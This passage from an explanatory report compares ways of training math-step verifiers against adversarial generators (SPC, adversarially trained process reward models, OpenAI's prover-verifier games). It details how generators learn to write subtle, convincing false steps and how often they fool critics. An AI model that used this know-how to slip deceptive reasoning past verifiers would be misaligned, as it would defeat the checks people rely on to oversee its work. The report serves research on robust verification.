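This risk is highest, at about 2.3%, when $p$ is near 0.4. With eight continuations, it stays below 0.1%. Chen and colleagues do not say how many continuations they used. About 90% of their training data came from problems that the solver initially solved in only one or two of four attempts. That success rate of 25–50% is close to where the risk peaks, although starting from part of a correct solution should raise the solver's chances.

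A true statement can mislead the solver and reduce its success rate to zero, and SPC would then label the statement an error. More continuations would not fix this, because the check measures whether a step stops this solver from succeeding, which is related to whether the step is false but not the same. The check also selects errors that the solver never recovers from, and these are probably harder to notice than average.

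### What the critic gained and where the gain came from

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three benchmarks with human labels, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps. The table shows its average accuracy on the two kinds of step, so guessing would score 50%.

| Benchmark | Before self-play | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, all problems | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
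| ProcessBench, grade-school problems only | 78.0% | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| PRM800K | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| DeltaBench (long reasoning) | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |

A reasoning model of the same size, a version of DeepSeek R1, scored 75.2% on ProcessBench, 71.4% on PRM800K and 50.9% on DeltaBench. SPC also did better than a reward model trained directly on PRM800K's human labels, which scored 69.7%, 73.6% and 58.5%.

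The critic improved on DeltaBench by accepting more of the correct steps, 68.2% instead of 45.9%, but the share of errors it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. That change is for the worse in a verifier that has to resist deception, at least on the long reasoning that current models write.

The critic also improves other models' answers when it checks each step and has the model rewrite any step it rejects. On 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 47.0% to 54.5%. Combining the critic with a majority vote over five attempts raised the Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, from 16.7% to 23.3%, or two more correct answers out of 30.

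On ProcessBench, 6.0 of the 6.9 points gained came in the first round, which used errors from a generator that had only imitated examples and had not yet been rewarded for fooling the critic. On PRM800K, most of the gain came in the second round, after the generator had trained against the critic. But the second round also used the first round's data, which about doubled the total, and the ablations don't include a run with the same amount of data from the original generator. SPC's success may owe more to good imitation of human-labelled errors than to adversarial training.

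Training made the generator better at deception. At first, 21.5% of its rewritten steps passed the label check, and 20.6% of those fooled the initial critic. After two rounds, the figures were 33.6% and 30.3%. The share of attempts that produced a real, undetected error, which is the product of the two rates, rose from 4.4% to 10.2%. The success rate of an untrained deceiver can therefore understate that of a trained one.

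The generator has to be trained to write steps that are wrong as well as convincing. When Chen and colleagues stopped penalising steps that failed to harm the solver, only 12.1% of the rewritten steps passed the check. The generator and critic also have to be well matched. After one round, the new generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on their games lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. When the team paired the new generator with the old critic instead, the generator won 32.5% of the time and the score rose to 77.7%.

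### A reward model trained against an adversary

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use the same division of labour in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a solution instead of only the whole. The reward model and the generator both start from Llama-3.1-8B. They take turns training for five steps while the other stays fixed, so the generator adapts its errors to the verifier much more often than in SPC. Half of the solution steps used to train the reward model are correct. The rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so the reward model keeps training on older kinds of errors.

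The generator earns 1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the reward model catches, and −1 for a correct step. Because a caught error always scores higher than a correct step, this reward agrees with the theoretical condition that fitting the role should come before being convincing. OpenAI's SRC reward breaks that condition. SPC gives −1 for both a caught error and a correct step.

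Juneja and colleagues label each step by comparing it with the corresponding step in a reference solution. Their program first requires the new step to be similar to the reference step but not identical. It then compares the formulas and numbers, and checks for faults such as division by zero or inconsistent units. This takes less compute than having a solver continue from each step many times, but the labels depend on the reference solution. In the problem about Shawna's father, one step correctly works out that he is 5 × 3 = 15 times as old as Aliya. The program might label this step as an error because the reference step gives Shawna's age as 9 instead.

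In one example, the generator's errors become subtler with training. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The problem asks for the probability of a 2 on the second roll. After 500 training steps, the generator's output counted three odd faces instead of two. After 3,000, it correctly gave probabilities of 2/6 and 1/6 for the two cases, but averaged them equally to get 1/4. The first roll is odd only a third of the time, so the right answer is 2/9. The later output replaces a short step with almost a whole solution and seems too different from the reference to pass the similarity test as described, so the filter may have been looser in practice.

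Juneja and colleagues tested the reward model by having it guide four solvers through five sets of problems. Their strongest trained baseline, ReST-MCTS, learns from errors that arise while a model searches for solutions, so the comparison is between training on adversarial errors and training on ordinary ones. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over this baseline, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. But the individual scores in their results table give smaller gains, about 2.3 points on average and 3.1 on JEEBench. The largest gain, 5.2 points, is on OlympiadBench. On MATH500, which comes from the same collection as the training problems, the baseline scored almost a point higher, so adversarial errors seem to have helped mainly on unfamiliar problems.

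The reward model appears to be weak where the generator is weak. It often failed to flag solutions that apply a theorem without checking its conditions, such as those that use the alternating series test on a series whose terms don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely manages to write such errors. Removing a bonus that keeps the generator's output varied lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Using a larger model for the generator helped more than using one for the reward model, although the larger model was the older Llama-2-13B.

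In another experiment, they used the finished reward model to train Gemma-3-12B on competition mathematics. This comes close to the helpful-only run missing from OpenAI's work, because Gemma never played a sneaky role and shared no weights with the generator.

| Source of the reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
| Correct final answer only | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
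| ReST-MCTS reward model | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
| Adversarially trained reward model | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% |

Here the model trained against a hardened verifier did better than the one trained only for correctness, whereas in OpenAI's experiment the prover trained only for correctness was more accurate. This fits the suspicion that some of OpenAI's legibility tax came from training one network for both roles. The support is weak because the improvement could also come from scoring individual steps, which gives more information than a single verdict on the final answer, and because nobody tested whether Gemma's solutions became easier to check.

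### Matching the source to the aim

| Source | How one knows the error is real | Subtlety | Adapts to the verifier | Model trained to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's ordinary mistakes | Answer key | Varies, probably higher on hard problems | No | None |
| Prover rewarded only for its score | Answer key | Depends on what the verifier misses | Yes | The prover itself |
| Untrained model asked for a flaw | Known correct answer | Limited by the model and prompt | No | None |
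| People | The person who inserted it | Can be high | Only if they see the verifier's verdicts | None |
| Noise in evidence | No error: the case stays acceptable | – | No | None |
| SPC's generator | A solver never recovers from it | Increases with training | Yes, between rounds | A separate generator |
| Juneja and colleagues' generator | Comparison with a reference step | Increases with training | Yes, every few updates | A separate generator |

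A solver's ordinary mistakes are enough to train a first verifier, as long as the solver still makes them. Flawed solutions written by a prompted model are better for a quick test. A verifier that accepts them isn't ready, but one that rejects them may still fail against a trained sneaky prover. People are most useful when there is no answer key or when a generator needs examples to start from. If the verifier rejects too many sound solutions, it needs harder correct examples, and adding more flawed ones could make the problem worse.

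A separate generator is the best-supported choice for training a verifier to withstand deliberate deception, though the evidence comes from mathematics and from models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. OpenAI's two-role training is still the only method here shown to help human readers. Neither SPC nor the adversarial reward model has had a comparable human study. The obvious next experiment is to train a helpful prover against a verifier that learned from a separate generator, then give the prover's solutions to people under a time limit.

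Training a separate generator never changes the helpful prover's weights, so it prevents direct leakage. The helpful prover can still learn whatever earns high scores, because its reward depends on the verifier. The developer also ends up with a model trained to mislead, as in red-teaming with a separate attacker. Chen and colleagues warn that someone could train a more general version to produce false information. Their own generator is narrower than a sneaky prover, since it rewrites one step of a correct solution instead of writing a whole solution. The developer can also keep the generator private or delete it, which isn't possible when the public uses a helpful prover with the same weights. But the verifier needs new errors to keep up with stronger provers, so the developer may have to keep the generator, continue to improve it, and guard its weights.
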